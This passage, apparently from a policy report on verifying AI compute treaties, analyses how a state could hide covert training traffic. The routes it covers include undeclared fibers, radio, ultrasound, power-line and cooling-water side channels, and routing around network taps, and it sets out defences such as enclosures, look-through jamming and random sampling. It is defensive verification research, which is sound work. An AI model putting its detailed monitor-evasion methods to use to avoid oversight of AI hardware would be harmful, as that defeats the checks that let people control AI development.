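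**The path between the ports** is the hardest part of an undeclared connection to find by searching. Optical fiber is less than a millimeter thick, and a host could hide it inside almost any solid object, according to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study of how data could bypass network taps. But the fiber still has to cross every wall between its two ends.

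The host can connect two pods directly, but a larger group normally needs a switch, which takes up space, gives off heat and does not appear in the declared inventory.

Whistleblower programs and interviews could also reveal an undeclared cable, since someone has to lay it. Baker and colleagues expect these methods to work better the more accomplices a violation needs, but laying a few cables may take very few people.

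The undeclared link can be slow. Compressed low-communication training might need only the 14 Mb/s calculated above, and an ordinary copper network cable carries 1 Gb/s. MIRI's 2024 report on verification treats even 500 Mb/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, as enough for a pod to join a distributed training run. Inspectors therefore have to check slow ports too, including those on the management network. The report also calls for the verifier to monitor the supply of approved low-bandwidth cables and equipment, so that a link declared as slow is not secretly fast.

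### How inspectors would look for one

The host would first declare a cabling plan listing every cable and the port at each end. Operators already make such plans for their own use. *A High-Performance Design, Implementation, Deployment, and Evaluation of The Slim Fly Network* (2023) describes scripts that compare the planned links with the output of a standard network discovery command. The scripts find miswired cables and missing or broken links, even while technicians are still wiring the cluster.

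Such software works for an operator who wants to find mistakes. Under a treaty, however, the host controls the switches that respond to the command, and a few cables connected to a separate switch would not show up in the scan. The plan is still useful because it gives inspectors something to compare with the building. It should cover devices as well as cables because, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a verifier who does not know which devices belonged to a cluster cannot tell whether the reports of its training are complete.

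The next step is a census of ports and transceivers. Checking only the cables on the host's list will never reveal an undeclared one, so inspectors have to check every port and confirm that it either holds a declared cable or is empty. The example pod has 256 scale-out ports, 128 storage ports and at least 32 management ports, so a data center with 800 such pods has more than 330,000. At one minute per port, a full census would take about 5,500 hours, or a month's work for 35 inspectors. That is feasible once, before the agreement takes effect, but not every week.

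To keep the census accurate, inspectors would close each unused port with a seal that the host cannot remove and replace without leaving a trace. For the verifier's own components, MIRI's side-channel study suggests transparent resin filled with reflective particles, whose random arrangement inspectors record. The same technique might work for ports. It reveals tampering that occurs after inspectors apply the seal, but not earlier alterations by the manufacturer.

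An enclosure reduces the number of places to watch. The study describes a sheet-metal box that covers at least five sides of a pod of eight racks and has doors for maintenance. Cables, cooling water and air pass through a few conduits, each with at least two right-angle bends. The metal and the bends are mainly meant to block radio and sound, which the next section covers, but the box also forces any extra cable to use a known opening or a new hole. At the openings, the verifier's equipment can convert each optical signal to an electrical one and back, so that no light from the host's machines leaves the box. Any fiber that bypassed this equipment would be a violation, whatever it carried.

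The host might also tunnel under the building and drill into a server through the floor. The study proposes putting a plate of tempered glass under each rack, because the glass shatters if anyone drills into it.

Cameras and controlled entrances cover the time between inspections. Harack and colleagues would use many inspectors at first, then bring them back when the host changes its equipment, when the verifier issues a challenge, and at random times. Between visits, cameras, radar, and sound and motion sensors would monitor for tampering without revealing what the chips compute. They think such monitoring can be designed to preserve the host's secrecy, which should make it easier to negotiate than access to traffic. The random visits have to be unannounced because a technician can remove a cable in seconds.

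None of these steps would reveal a port or transceiver hidden inside a server. For that, inspectors have to open the machine, which takes it out of service, or X-ray it and compare the image with one of a reference unit known to be good. Inspectors already do this to find counterfeit electronics. The method should work fairly well here because a network adapter is large. Harack and colleagues say that no known method can check all the transistors of an advanced chip without destroying it, but a search for extra ports does not need that level of detail. The comparison would fail if the manufacturer had altered every unit in the same way, including the reference, because the images would match.

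The most thorough check is to take sampled hardware away and dismantle it. The inspectors then have as much time as they want, and the host cannot know what they are able to find. The side-channel study leaves open whether a teardown would find the best-hidden devices, and offers only an intuition that it would deter the host. Dismantling ten racks, at about $4 million each, could also destroy $40 million of equipment. Inspectors could reduce this cost by dismantling only the cheap parts that make good hiding places.

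### What random checks can find

Suppose a fraction *p* of the devices in a facility are altered, and inspectors examine *n* of them at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability of finding at least one altered device is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the host has altered 1% of its devices, 300 checks find at least one of them with about 95% probability, by the same arithmetic as for the 300 covert acts earlier. The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the facility, so checking is an efficient way to catch a host that has to modify many machines.

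If one cable in 10,000 is undeclared, the same 300 checks have only a 3% chance of finding it. In a building with 10,000 cables, inspectors would have to trace 9,500 of them to raise that chance to 95%.

The low figure is realistic for covert training. The 800 pods in the example have 204,800 scale-out links. If the host trains a model across 20 of the pods, which contain 5,120 GPUs, and gives each pod one undeclared fiber, about one cable in 10,000 is undeclared. If the host adds a fiber to all 800 pods, about 0.4% of the cables are undeclared, and 300 random checks would find at least one with 69% probability. Random checks therefore do more to limit the scale of a violation than to prevent it.

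If the cable stays in place, unannounced monthly inspections of 300 randomly chosen cables raise the chance of finding the one in 10,000 from 3% to about 31% over a year. Under the deterrence condition given earlier, the loss from getting caught would then have to be a little over three times the gain from cheating, compared with 33 times for a single inspection.

These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that inspectors recognize every altered device they examine. If they recognize only a fraction *d* of them, *p* becomes *p* × *d*. With *d* at 10%, which might be too high for a quick look at a well-hidden adapter, the 95% in the first example falls to 26%. The formula also assumes that the sample can include the undeclared cable, so inspectors have to choose at random from the ports and cables they find in the building, not from the host's list.

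Harack and colleagues draw the same distinction for altered hardware in general. Random inspection can constrain a host that has to alter many devices, but if one altered device is enough to bypass the whole system, they consider it infeasible to rule one out by inspecting finished hardware. A host that needs only one undeclared fiber per pod is close to the second case, so spot checks alone cannot support a claim that no undeclared link exists.

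The alternative is complete control of a boundary, in which the verifier knows every opening and watches them all continuously. Inspectors no longer have to search for one cable among 200,000, because any cable leaving the enclosure must pass through a watched opening. They can still use sampling to test whether seals, cameras and walls are intact, and it is still the only practical way to look inside the machines. A hidden adapter there would be of little use if its cable could not leave the enclosure.

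### Indirect signs at the capture points

Monitors may still find signs of secret work on the declared links, because chips doing secret work have less time for declared work. Baker and colleagues list three signs of large undeclared use: declared jobs seem unnecessarily slow, the chips draw more power than those jobs need, and detailed physical measurements differ from what the jobs should produce.

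If the host declares that a pod is training with others but diverts it to a secret run, the scale-out taps should record less traffic than the declared job requires. If the host declares the pod idle, a power meter should show it drawing more power than an idle pod would. The storage taps may record the secret run's training text or checkpoints, unless the host keeps these on drives inside the servers or runs another undeclared cable to the storage system.

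If an undeclared cable joins two pods in the same building, the edge tap may still record the instructions coming in or the finished model going out. A cable that leads outside bypasses the edge tap, which makes the taps between pods more useful. Cankaya and colleagues recommend these internal taps as an additional defense and suggest checking whether the chips' total output matches their capacity.

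The main weakness of all this evidence is its imprecision. The 20 pods in the covert run are 2.5% of the data center, so an estimate of total computing with a 5% margin of error would not reveal them. Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chips suit agreements in which a small undeclared fraction is not a major concern. Separate accounts for each pod would be much more sensitive, because a pod that did only secret work would have almost no declared output. The host could instead take a small share of every pod's time, but it would then need an undeclared cable to each pod, and random inspections would be much more likely to find one. Accounting and inspection therefore reinforce each other, though nobody has tested the combination.

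The cable might also connect declared chips to undeclared ones that keep no records. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip could require a certificate from the others before working with them, or that the cluster's main processor could record the identity of every chip. Both options depend on security features inside the host's chips, which they consider difficult to protect against a state.

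### Rack, pod or building

The verifier can draw the controlled boundary around each rack, each pod or the whole building. A smaller boundary leaves less communication unobserved but needs more enclosures and monitored openings. The table uses the pod from MIRI's side-channel study, which has eight racks of 72 GPUs, making it larger than the 256-GPU example pod.

| Boundary | Declared links that cross it | What stays unobserved inside | Cost |
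|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | All links to other racks | Communication among 72 GPUs | No estimate; eight times as many enclosures as for pods |
| Pod | A handful for self-contained inference, hundreds for training across pods | Communication among 576 GPUs | $35,000–150,000 per pod in materials |
| Building | The edge links | All communication between pods | No estimate; mostly guards and inspections |

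A boundary around the building has the fewest openings, but the cable in the main example, a fiber between two pods, never crosses it. Even perfect control of that boundary would leave covert training across the whole data center undetected and would only make it harder to get the results out. Buildings are also harder to inspect than the equipment in them. According to the study, inspectors can compare standardized parts, such as servers, with an official design more easily than they can a building's structure.

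A boundary around each rack would expose any cable between racks. It makes most sense where a treaty restricts even small jobs, but it would not stop secret inference, because a modern rack has enough memory for more than two copies of even the largest models, according to the same study. For large training runs, the extra enclosures would help the verifier little, since 576 GPUs are still a small fraction of what such a run needs.

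The pod is therefore probably the best place to start. Its cost in the table is about 0.1–0.5% of the price of the eight racks, or roughly $12–52 million for 200,000 GPUs. Most of this would probably pay for power filters and radio equipment to counter channels that need no cable. The steel for the enclosure costs only a few hundred dollars per pod, although making it into a box costs more. All these figures come from three weeks of research by one author, who calls them a work in progress and expects states to build and attack a prototype before relying on the design.

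The cost also depends on what the pod does. If it can answer requests independently of other pods, the verifier needs only a handful of 200 or 400 Gb/s transceivers to control its optical links. Operators often process prompts in one pod and generate answers in another, which adds fast links between the two. The verifier could enclose both pods together, or the operator could run both stages in one pod. For pods used together for training, converting every optical signal at the boundary takes hundreds of transceivers per pod and could cost several percent of the servers' price.

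Boundaries also work better in combination. Harack and colleagues describe nested boundaries around pods and the building, so that outgoing data leaves a record at each. A cable from a pod to the outside would have to pass through both boundaries, and one between two pods would have to pass through both pods' enclosures. They also suggest leaving at least a few feet between each pod and other equipment. Any cable between pods would then have to either cross a gap that cameras can watch or run under the floor.

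Maintenance is the most frequent reason to open an enclosure. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 96 a day among 200,000 GPUs, based on the failure rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 training. Harack and colleagues want an inspector present whenever technicians work on a pod's hardware, but say the resulting loss of efficiency still needs study.

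The operator could instead do repairs in monthly batches. At that failure rate, a pod of 576 GPUs has about eight failures a month. If each failure disabled only one GPU, at most about 1.5% of the pod would be idle before the next visit. The loss would be larger if one failed part stopped a whole server, but spare machines inside the enclosure could cover some of it. The verifier would then supervise one scheduled opening per pod each month, or about 350 a month for the whole data center, instead of 96 repairs a day.

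## Hidden channels that need no cable: radio, sound and power lines

A pod sealed against undeclared cables can still leak data. Its chips give off radio waves, its power lines and cooling pipes pass through the wall, and its racks stand on the same floor as the next pod's. Wolf et al. (2026) define a side channel as a medium in which information about a computer's state is unintentionally present. A host could use the same media on purpose to send data to another pod or an outside receiver, and network taps would not record it.

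MIRI's side-channel study of May 2026 examines how far a verifier could suppress such channels by adding equipment to an existing data center. It treats a leak of a few kilobits per second as acceptable, because blocking all leakage would cost far more and this rate is thousands of times too slow for training across pods. At 5 kbit/s, copying out a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters would take more than three years.

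This allowance applies to each rack or pod, so the total grows with their number. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 174 pods of 576 GPUs each. If each pod leaked 1 kbit/s, together they could export roughly 0.01% of the cluster's answers, although the host would have to collect the data from every pod and get it out of the building.

### Published rates

The table gives orders of magnitude from the study's experiments and estimates. Most of the experiments used short distances and laboratory conditions, so a host probably could not reach these figures in a working data center, but a defense must be able to contain them.

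| Path | Order of magnitude | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Radio from ordinary memory chips | 100 kbit/s | Metal enclosure, jamming |
| Ultrasound through air | 100 kbit/s | Metal panels, bent ducts, jamming |
| Vibration through metal | 10 Mbit/s | Air gaps, vibration isolation |
| Sound through cooling water | 1 Mbit/s | A break in the water column |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | 100 kbit/s (estimate) | Grounding |
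| Electrical signals in power lines | At least several Mbit/s | Filters, jamming |
| Vibration sensed through optical fiber | 1 Mbit/s (estimate) | Conversion at the boundary |

Cankaya, who wrote the study, had been much less worried a month earlier. In his April 2026 research note, he judged the risk negligible as long as the facility had rudimentary defenses such as radio jamming and acoustic noise, but he left the design of those defenses to others. He put one of the fastest known channels, radio from memory chips, at about 1 kbit/s over 3 meters, so a single question and answer of tens of kilobytes would take minutes to send. Most of the known attacks also relied on parts that AI servers lack, such as speakers or hard-drive lights.

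The May study cites a 2020 experiment, BitJabber, in which ordinary memory chips sent about 100 kbit/s through a concrete wall, a hundred times the April figure, without any hidden hardware. Purpose-built hardware is faster still. Household power-line modems carry megabits per second, while software alone has sent about 1 kbit/s over a power line. A state that can hide transmitters in its own servers might therefore come close to the 14 Mb/s that compressed training across pods could need. The April conclusion holds only if the defenses can contain such transmitters or inspectors can find them.

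The study's design does not defend against magnetic and thermal channels because physics limits them to low data rates. Magnetic signals have passed through metal barriers at 5 to 100 bit/s, over up to 1.5 meters. At 100 bit/s, a channel could still send one short answer within five minutes, so the design does not rule out the smallest violations.

### The Shannon–Hartley law

The study relies on a result from information theory that limits the data rate of any noisy channel:

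*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *C* is the maximum rate in bits per second, *B* the width of the frequency band in hertz, *S* the power of the signal and *N* the power of the noise. The width of the band limits how many separate pulses per second a sender can transmit. The signal-to-noise ratio, *S*/*N*, limits how many different strengths of pulse the receiver can distinguish. The law covers every method of encoding, so the verifier does not have to know which one the host uses.

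Suppose the host can use a radio band 1 GHz wide. If the signal is as strong as the noise, *S*/*N* is 1 and the band can carry up to 1 Gbit/s. To hold it to 1 kbit/s, the verifier needs

log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) = 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 10⁻⁶,

which gives *S*/*N* ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁷. The signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Engineers express such ratios in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so the target is about −62 dB.

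The verifier can work on both sides of the ratio. Let *P* be the strongest signal the host can send without getting caught, *a* the fraction of it that passes through the wall, and *J* the power of the verifier's jamming. Then

*C* ≤ *B* log₂(1 + *P* × *a* / *J*).

Inspections and sensors reduce *P*, enclosures and filters reduce *a*, and jammers raise *J*. If the wall weakens the signal by 40 dB and the jamming is 22 dB stronger than *P*, the result is the required −62 dB.

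This calculation assumes that the wall weakens the signal but not the jamming. This holds when the receiver is in another pod with its own jammer. If the receiver is in the corridor and the only jammer is inside the box with the transmitter, the wall weakens both equally. The ratio then stays at −22 dB, which allows about 10 Mbit/s, unless the wall weakens the signal so much that ordinary background noise drowns it out. The verifier would need a better wall or a second source of noise outside the box.

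The jamming also has to cover the whole band. If it left a gap of 1 MHz in which signal and noise were equally strong, the host could send up to 1 Mbit/s through the gap, a thousand times the target.

### Metal enclosures and jamming

Sheet metal blocks radio very well. At the frequency BitJabber used, one millimeter of mild steel would in theory weaken a signal by more than 1,000 dB, but in practice signals escape through doors, seams and ducts. According to the study, tests indicate that some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency (NSA) specification weaken signals by about 100 dB over most of the relevant radio frequencies. ETS-Lindgren's *Model 5261-1 Shielded Rack Enclosure* (2026), a product data sheet, advertises up to 80 dB of shielding for a single rack, with built-in power filters and panels for fiber.

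Shielding also has some experimental support as a security measure. *EMI Shielding for Use in Side-Channel Security* (Dobkin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) relates a shield's strength to the signal-to-noise ratio of leaked emissions, and uses measurements on real hardware to show when shielding gives very high security.

AI pods are harder to shield because they need large flows of air, heavy power cables and many optical links, all of which require openings. According to the study, a cheap enclosure probably would not match the NSA-grade ones. In addition to the bent ducts already described, the study proposes covering the air openings with metal honeycomb and using jamming against the remaining leakage. Sheet metal between the racks blocks strong signals over short distances. Inspectors can test an enclosure without opening a server by switching on a transmitter inside and measuring how much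 of its signal escapes.

Directional jammers inside the enclosure aim radio noise at the racks. This noise can be orders of magnitude stronger than what servers normally emit, yet too weak to harm the electronics. The enclosure keeps the noise from spreading, which may also help with laws against jamming, although the study does not address this.

A host could overcome a jammer with a stronger transmitter, so the verifier also needs a sensor. But the jamming would normally blind the sensor as well. The study borrows a solution from electronic warfare called look-through jamming, which has two forms:

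- **Interrupted:** The jammer stops for a brief moment that the host cannot predict, and the sensor listens. The silence can be so short that a hidden transmitter has no time to react, and its signal is already on the way to the sensor.
- **Continuous:** The jammer never stops, but the sensor knows the exact noise pattern and subtracts it. Researchers have suppressed the noise by 39 dB in this way, a factor of about 8,000, using ordinary radio equipment.

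The host's receiver does not know the noise pattern, so it cannot subtract it. A weak signal would therefore be lost in the noise, while a strong one would set off the sensor. The verifier could also keep the sensor's full sensitivity secret, so the host would not know how weak a signal had to be to avoid detection.

The sensors must not reveal the host's secret data, which limits what they may report. In Cankaya's later working paper, the sensors send the verifier nothing but an alarm when they detect a violation, and both sides occasionally check that the sensors work as specified.

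### Power lines

Power cables are the hardest path to close because they have to pass through the wall and carry current. A filter can block high frequencies, but it must let through the 50 or 60 Hz supply and, to avoid wasting power, frequencies up to at least ten times higher. Commercial filters built to protect government secrets typically let through a band of frequencies in the kilohertz range.

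The study calculates that a 10 kHz band could carry at most 10 kbit/s per cable if signal and noise are equally strong, and about 67 kbit/s if the signal is a hundred times stronger. The 64 power cables of an eight-rack pod could together carry between 640 kbit/s and 4.3 Mbit/s. Filters alone would therefore leave a capacity hundreds or thousands of times above the target.

The verifier can close most of the remaining gap by feeding noise into each cable and subtracting it at a sensor, as in continuous look-through jamming. According to the study, this should reduce the limit to tens of bits per second per cable. By the Shannon–Hartley law, limiting the 64 cables to a combined 1 kbit/s requires noise about 30 dB stronger than the signal on each one. This should be easier than achieving the 62 dB needed for radio, but the equipment has to connect safely to high-voltage lines, and that connection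 would account for much of its cost.

### Sound, vibration and cooling water

Sound passes poorly from air into metal, so a single steel panel weakens airborne ultrasound by about 88 dB. Each right-angle bend in an air duct weakens it by only 15–25 dB. A duct with two bends therefore blocks 30–50 dB, and sound would escape mainly through the ducts. For this reason, the study advises against pointing the vents of neighboring pods at each other. Look-through jamming also works against sound, and the timing is easier than for radio because sound travels much more slowly.

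An airborne ultrasound transmitter also has to be exposed to the air, so it is hard to hide from an inspector, and AI servers have no legitimate use for one.

Vibration in solids could be faster, but the verifier can interrupt it by leaving air between the racks and placing vibration isolation under them. Breaking the electrical contact between the racks and the enclosure stops electrical signals from passing through the metal.

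Cooling pipes can carry sound and electrical signals, through both the metal and the water. The study proposes grounding the pipes to the enclosure and letting the water fall through open air into a tank inside the enclosure. The fall through air breaks the path for sound, and grounding the tank diverts electrical signals. A transparent plastic tank would also let inspectors see whether anyone has run a cable through the pipe.

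### Light in a tapped fiber

Even a declared fiber with a tap on it could carry hidden data, because a tap normally reads only the expected signal. The host could add light at a wavelength the tap's receiver does not detect, or vary a property it does not measure, such as polarization. Fiber is also sensitive to vibration, and commercial instruments use it as a microphone over kilometers.

Converting the light to electrical signals and back at the boundary removes these channels, because the verifier's own laser retransmits the bits and none of the host's light gets out. Like an active tap, the converter can also erase signals hidden in the timing. Data hidden in the bits themselves passes through unchanged and needs other defenses.

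Cankaya and colleagues include such a gateway in their design for the edge but have not yet built a demonstration device. Where pods train together, converting every link may cost too much, so the verifier may have to use passive taps instead. One sensor could then switch at random among many fibers and look for unusual light. This would deter hidden signals but, unlike conversion, would not put a firm limit on them.

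### What containment would cost

The study estimates that materials would cost $35,000–150,000 per eight-rack pod, or 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks, assuming mass production for AI data centers worldwide.

The range is wide mainly because power filters have no price for large volumes. Manufacturers currently make them in small numbers, mostly to order and by hand. For the low end, Cankaya doubled the cost of a filter's main components to allow for assembly and testing. If production cannot be automated as he hopes, the real cost could be well above this low estimate.

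Guards and inspections are extra. So is conversion of all the optical links of a training pod, which alone could exceed the entire estimate.

According to the study, a verifier short of time should first defend against power-line signals and radio from ordinary components, since both can carry a lot of data without hidden hardware. The verifier could add the other defenses as filter production grows or if it suspects the host of more elaborate methods.

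The closed facility where the parties check challenged data needs much stricter protection, because the verifier's computers there handle the host's model weights and customer data. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. But the facility might be as small as three racks, so the host could guard it far more heavily than a whole data center.

### What remains untested

The design comes from three weeks of desk research, and no one has published a test of the whole system. Steel enclosures, power filters and radio sensors all exist separately, but the low leakage rate depends on them working together around a pod that needs megawatts of power and constant cooling.

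Cankaya's later working paper still lists the main parts as open problems. Someone has yet to demonstrate look-through jamming against the different channels, which he considers an easy project for electrical engineers using ordinary components. Power filters and tamper-evident enclosures need designs that factories can produce quickly in large numbers. Existing products aim for almost no leakage in a few secure rooms, whereas a treaty could tolerate more leakage but would need thousands of enclosures. He also wants an attacking team to try to run undeclared work on monitored hardware and get the results out.

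False alarms could undermine even sensors that can detect hidden signals. A reader of Cankaya's working paper objected that a host could keep its cheating within the normal range of false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. The comment was about AI systems that screen the host's records, but the same could happen with radio and sound sensors in a building full of fans and power supplies. Unless a sensor that sends only an alarm also keeps a recording on site, the parties may be unable to tell a hidden transmitter from a faulty power supply.

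## Routing traffic around the tapped links

Even if the host has declared every cable, it can avoid the taps by configuring its switches to send traffic along any route that has no tap. In a research note, Cankaya therefore says the verifier should make sure that every communication path it wants to monitor has at least one tap.

### Coverage as a cut in a graph

Engineers can draw a network as a graph, with a point for each device and a line for each cable. The points must include everything that can pass data on, which means servers and storage machines as well as switches. Taps separate two groups of chips if the tapped cables form what graph theorists call a cut, meaning that deleting them from the graph leaves no path between the groups.

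The test assumes that every switch can forward data from any port to any other, however the host has configured it. If the host later rewrites its routing tables, the data can only take paths that the test has already counted.

If the taps do not form a cut, a verifier can use the graph to calculate the most data per second that could pass between the groups unrecorded. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, this rate equals the lowest total capacity of any set of untapped cables whose removal would leave no untapped path between the groups. The verifier can then compare that maximum with the data rates that different violations require.

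A small network might have 16 servers, four leaf switches and two spine switches. Each leaf connects to four servers and has one cable to each spine, so there are eight leaf–spine cables.

| Taps in place | Untapped path between servers on different leaves? |
|---|---|
| All eight leaf–spine cables | No, and every packet passes two taps |
| All but one | No, but some packets pass only one tap |
| All but two on the same spine | Yes, between the two leaves those cables serve |
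| All eight, but every server also connects to an untapped storage switch | Yes, between any two servers |
| All eight, and all 16 cables to the storage switch | No |

One missing tap does not let traffic between leaves escape monitoring, because that traffic must go up to a spine on one cable and down on another. Two missing taps on the same spine leave a complete route between two leaves unmonitored.

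These leaf–spine taps don't record traffic between two servers on the same leaf, because the leaf switch sends it directly from one to the other. How much traffic this hides depends on the layout. In the "rail" layout, which Cisco (2026) shows in a diagram of AI networks, the first GPU of every server in a group connects to one leaf, the second GPU of every server to another, and so on. Each leaf then reaches every server in the group. With the fast links inside each server, the GPUs can exchange data across the whole group without using a spine.

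Cankaya still expects the leaf–spine cables to be the lowest practical place for taps inside most pods, because the links below them are more numerous and often unsuitable for splitters. Taps at this level can therefore support claims about communication between leaves or between pods, but traffic inside a pod needs other checks.

### Detours over storage, front-end and management networks

The storage switch in the example is meant only to connect the 16 servers to disks, but it also connects them to each other. The same can happen in a real pod. The 256-GPU example pod has 128 storage ports of 200 Gb/s, which together can carry 25.6 Tb/s in each direction. Ordinary training of the 671-billion-parameter model across pods needs about 1.07 Tb/s each way. The storage ports could carry about 24 times that, though the switches that join the storage networks of different pods may have less capacity.

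The two pods can also exchange gradients through a shared file, which one pod writes and the other reads a minute later. No packet then travels directly between the pods, so the graph has to include storage machines. Taps on the storage network would record both the write and the read.

The host could also route traffic over the front-end network, which carries user requests and administrators' commands. In Cisco's diagram, this network has its own switches in each rack and its own spine, so two servers can exchange data over it without the data leaving the building. A tap on the building's uplinks would miss that exchange, so to separate the pods from each other, the verifier also needs a tap on each pod's front-end connection.

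The management network is slower but may still be fast enough for compressed low-communication training, if the server's service processor can pass data to the main system at a reasonable speed. A 1 Gb/s port has about 70 times the capacity that such training might need.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin include this problem in their proposed protocol for bandwidth limits. The host has to attest that the monitoring program accounts for all links between servers and that nobody has altered the readings. A verifier who distrusts the host would have to check the first claim against the building's cabling.

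### Ordinary features that open or hide a path

**Load balancing.** Large networks have many equally short routes between two servers, and switches spread packets over them. Nokia's validated design for AI clusters, for example, includes dynamic load balancing. A switch typically chooses a route by applying a formula to each packet's address fields. The host's software writes those fields, so it can steer packets onto a chosen cable without changing the switch configuration. Load balancing also gives the host an innocent explanation for gaps in the records. If one of eight parallel cables has no tap, about an eighth of the lawful traffic will also be missing from the records.

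A single link can have the same problem. One common type of short-range 400 Gb/s link uses 16 fibers, eight in each direction, and each fiber carries a 50 Gb/s stream. A splitter on one fiber copies only an eighth of the traffic in one direction. Cankaya lists this division of traffic among fibers as one of the unresolved questions for optical taps.

Operators install spare failover links that carry nothing until another link fails. If a verifier leaves these idle links untapped to save money, the host can open an unmonitored route by reporting a fault. Many commercial inline monitoring systems also have a bypass that restores the connection if the monitor loses power, because their customers care more about uptime than about complete records. Under a treaty, the host could cut the power to send traffic through that bypass untapped. A second tap, held in reserve in case the first fails, would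 protect the pod's revenue without creating this gap.

Cankaya and colleagues expect operators to divide the gateway's work at the edge among many units, perhaps one per pod, because a single central device would need an extreme amount of memory to track every connection. They consider the chips covered only if every connection to the outside eventually passes through a gateway. With several gateways, this condition has to hold for each one, including during repairs.

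When storage traffic and ordinary server traffic share a switch, only the switch's settings keep them separate. The host controls those settings, so the graph should treat a shared switch as connecting everything plugged into it.

### Optical circuit switches

An optical circuit switch directs light from one fiber into another, often with tiny movable mirrors, and does not read packets. The operator can move the mirrors to change which machines are directly connected without touching a cable. Google uses these switches inside its pods of TPUs, the AI chips it designs.

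Suppose pods A and B and a packet switch all have declared cables to one optical circuit switch, and the taps are on the cables between the two switches. In the declared setting, traffic from A goes through the optical switch to the packet switch, then back through the optical switch to B, passing the taps. If the host turns the optical switch's mirrors so that A connects directly to B, the traffic passes no tap. Inspectors who compare the cabling with the plan will still find every cable in its declared place.

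The verifier can use the graph test to find this weakness in advance by assuming that the optical switch, like any other switch, can connect any of its ports. The path from A to B through the optical switch then contains no tapped cable, so coverage fails the test even while the mirrors are in their declared position. Moving the taps to the cables between the pods and the optical switch would fix this, because the light would pass through those cables at every mirror setting.

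Google's links are especially unsuited to passive taps. According to Cankaya, they carry traffic in both directions on one fiber at the same wavelength, and separating the directions loses a lot of light. The optical switches already account for much of the light loss the link can tolerate. The verifier could ask for transceivers that use a separate fiber for each direction, but this would give up the main benefit of Google's design, which halves the number of optical switches needed. Faster transceivers might restore that benefit by carrying the same traffic over fewer links.

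If taps cannot go on the pod side, the verifier has to know the mirror settings. The simplest arrangement would be to freeze them during a declared job. But operators use these switches partly to replace broken machines quickly, so a complete freeze would leave more chips idle. Logging each change would be less disruptive, but a log produced by the host's own controller is only another declaration by the host. The verifier would need independent evidence, which could come from a sealed controller whose commands both sides can record.

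### Separation, matching records and rate limits

Removing the cable is the most reliable way to remove a path. According to Cankaya's working paper, an inference pod can keep all fast communication between its chips inside the pod, so it needs no scale-out cables to other pods. Training on many pods needs those cables, so the verifier has to either tap them or draw the boundary around the whole training cluster and be unable to check traffic between the pods.

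Physical separation also helps where several networks have to remain. An operator who replaces its switches can give the compute, storage, front-end and management networks separate equipment, so that traffic cannot cross between them inside a switch. The verifier can then match the monitoring to each network's speed. Cankaya considers adding taps to existing cables more practical in the near term, so verifiers would often have to work with shared switches.

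Separate switches do not fully isolate the networks, because most servers connect to more than one network. A server can receive data on its scale-out port and resend it on its storage port. Each network therefore needs its own taps or limits, even if no switch joins it to another.

Comparing records from successive taps can reveal unexpected routing. In the example network, every packet between leaf switches passes one tap on the way into a spine and another on the way out. If the first tap records a packet and no second tap does, the packet may have left the spine through an unmonitored port. The comparison should cover only the packet's contents, because switches can rewrite parts of the header. It also has to allow for lost packets and for switches that add gradients together, since their output matches none of the inputs.

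Matching records from two taps works best where the taps hash all traffic, as Cankaya proposes for the edge and the storage network. If each tap recorded an independent random 0.01% of packets, only one packet in 100 million would appear in both records on average. On the scale-out network, the verifier would have to coordinate the taps to monitor both sides of a switch at the same moment, or compare total traffic instead of individual packets. Matching also cannot reveal traffic that avoids both taps, because that traffic creates no mismatch between their records.

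**Rate limits** suit networks that need little bandwidth for lawful work. Restarts, sensor readings and occasional firmware updates could probably run over a management connection limited to 1 Mb/s per pod, while the compressed training run would need about 14 Mb/s. The limit applies whatever the traffic contains, so the verifier could prevent large training runs without analyzing the traffic. It would still have to record the traffic to stop brief instructions and answers as well.

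The storage network cannot work under such a tight limit. Cankaya cites documentation for DeepSeek's file system that shows peaks of about 40 GB/s and an average of about 3 GB/s. Even the average is about 24 Gb/s, more than ten times what training across pods needs if the pods exchange uncompressed data every 500 steps. The verifier therefore has to know what the storage traffic contains.

To narrow the problem, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the host first load a model onto a server the verifier trusts, which would check that the model is allowed and then send it to the cluster. The limit on the remaining storage traffic could then be lower, although training data and checkpoints would still need exceptions.

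Full hashing of storage traffic also has a capacity limit. To save money, Cankaya sizes the processors for about 3 Tb/s per pod, or about 12% of what the storage ports can carry, on the assumption that pods rarely peak together. If the host filled all the links at once, some traffic would pass without being hashed, so the host would have to avoid doing this. The taps can measure the load, so the agreement could treat an overload as a breach even if nobody knows what the extra traffic was.

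### Random sampling of 256 links

The verifier can record only a sample of the scale-out traffic. If it tapped only some of the links, the host would send its hidden traffic over the others. Cankaya's design therefore puts splitters on all 256 links of the example pod and uses an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to the recorder.

Suppose hidden traffic runs on *k* of the 256 links. Each random draw then has a *k*/256 chance of landing on one of them. By the same formula as for random inspections, the chance of observing the traffic at least once in *m* independent draws is

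*P* = 1 − (1 − *k*/256)ᵐ.

| Links with hidden traffic | 100 draws | 300 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 69% | 98% |
| 4 | 79% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At one draw per second, 1,000 draws take about 17 minutes. Spreading the traffic over more links speeds up detection, so the host does best to use a single link. Sampling works much better here than it does for undeclared cables, because the links with splitters include every declared route and the verifier can sample them continuously without sending anyone into the building.

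The supply of optical switches may limit how widely verifiers can use this method. Cankaya estimates that sampling all the world's AI pods would take about 390,600 switches, given the number of chips expected for 2027. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023 and, by one forecast, will make more than 50,000 in 2029. He thinks low demand has limited output more than any basic production problem has. He also wants research into other ways to sample light.

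The 98% figure depends on three conditions.

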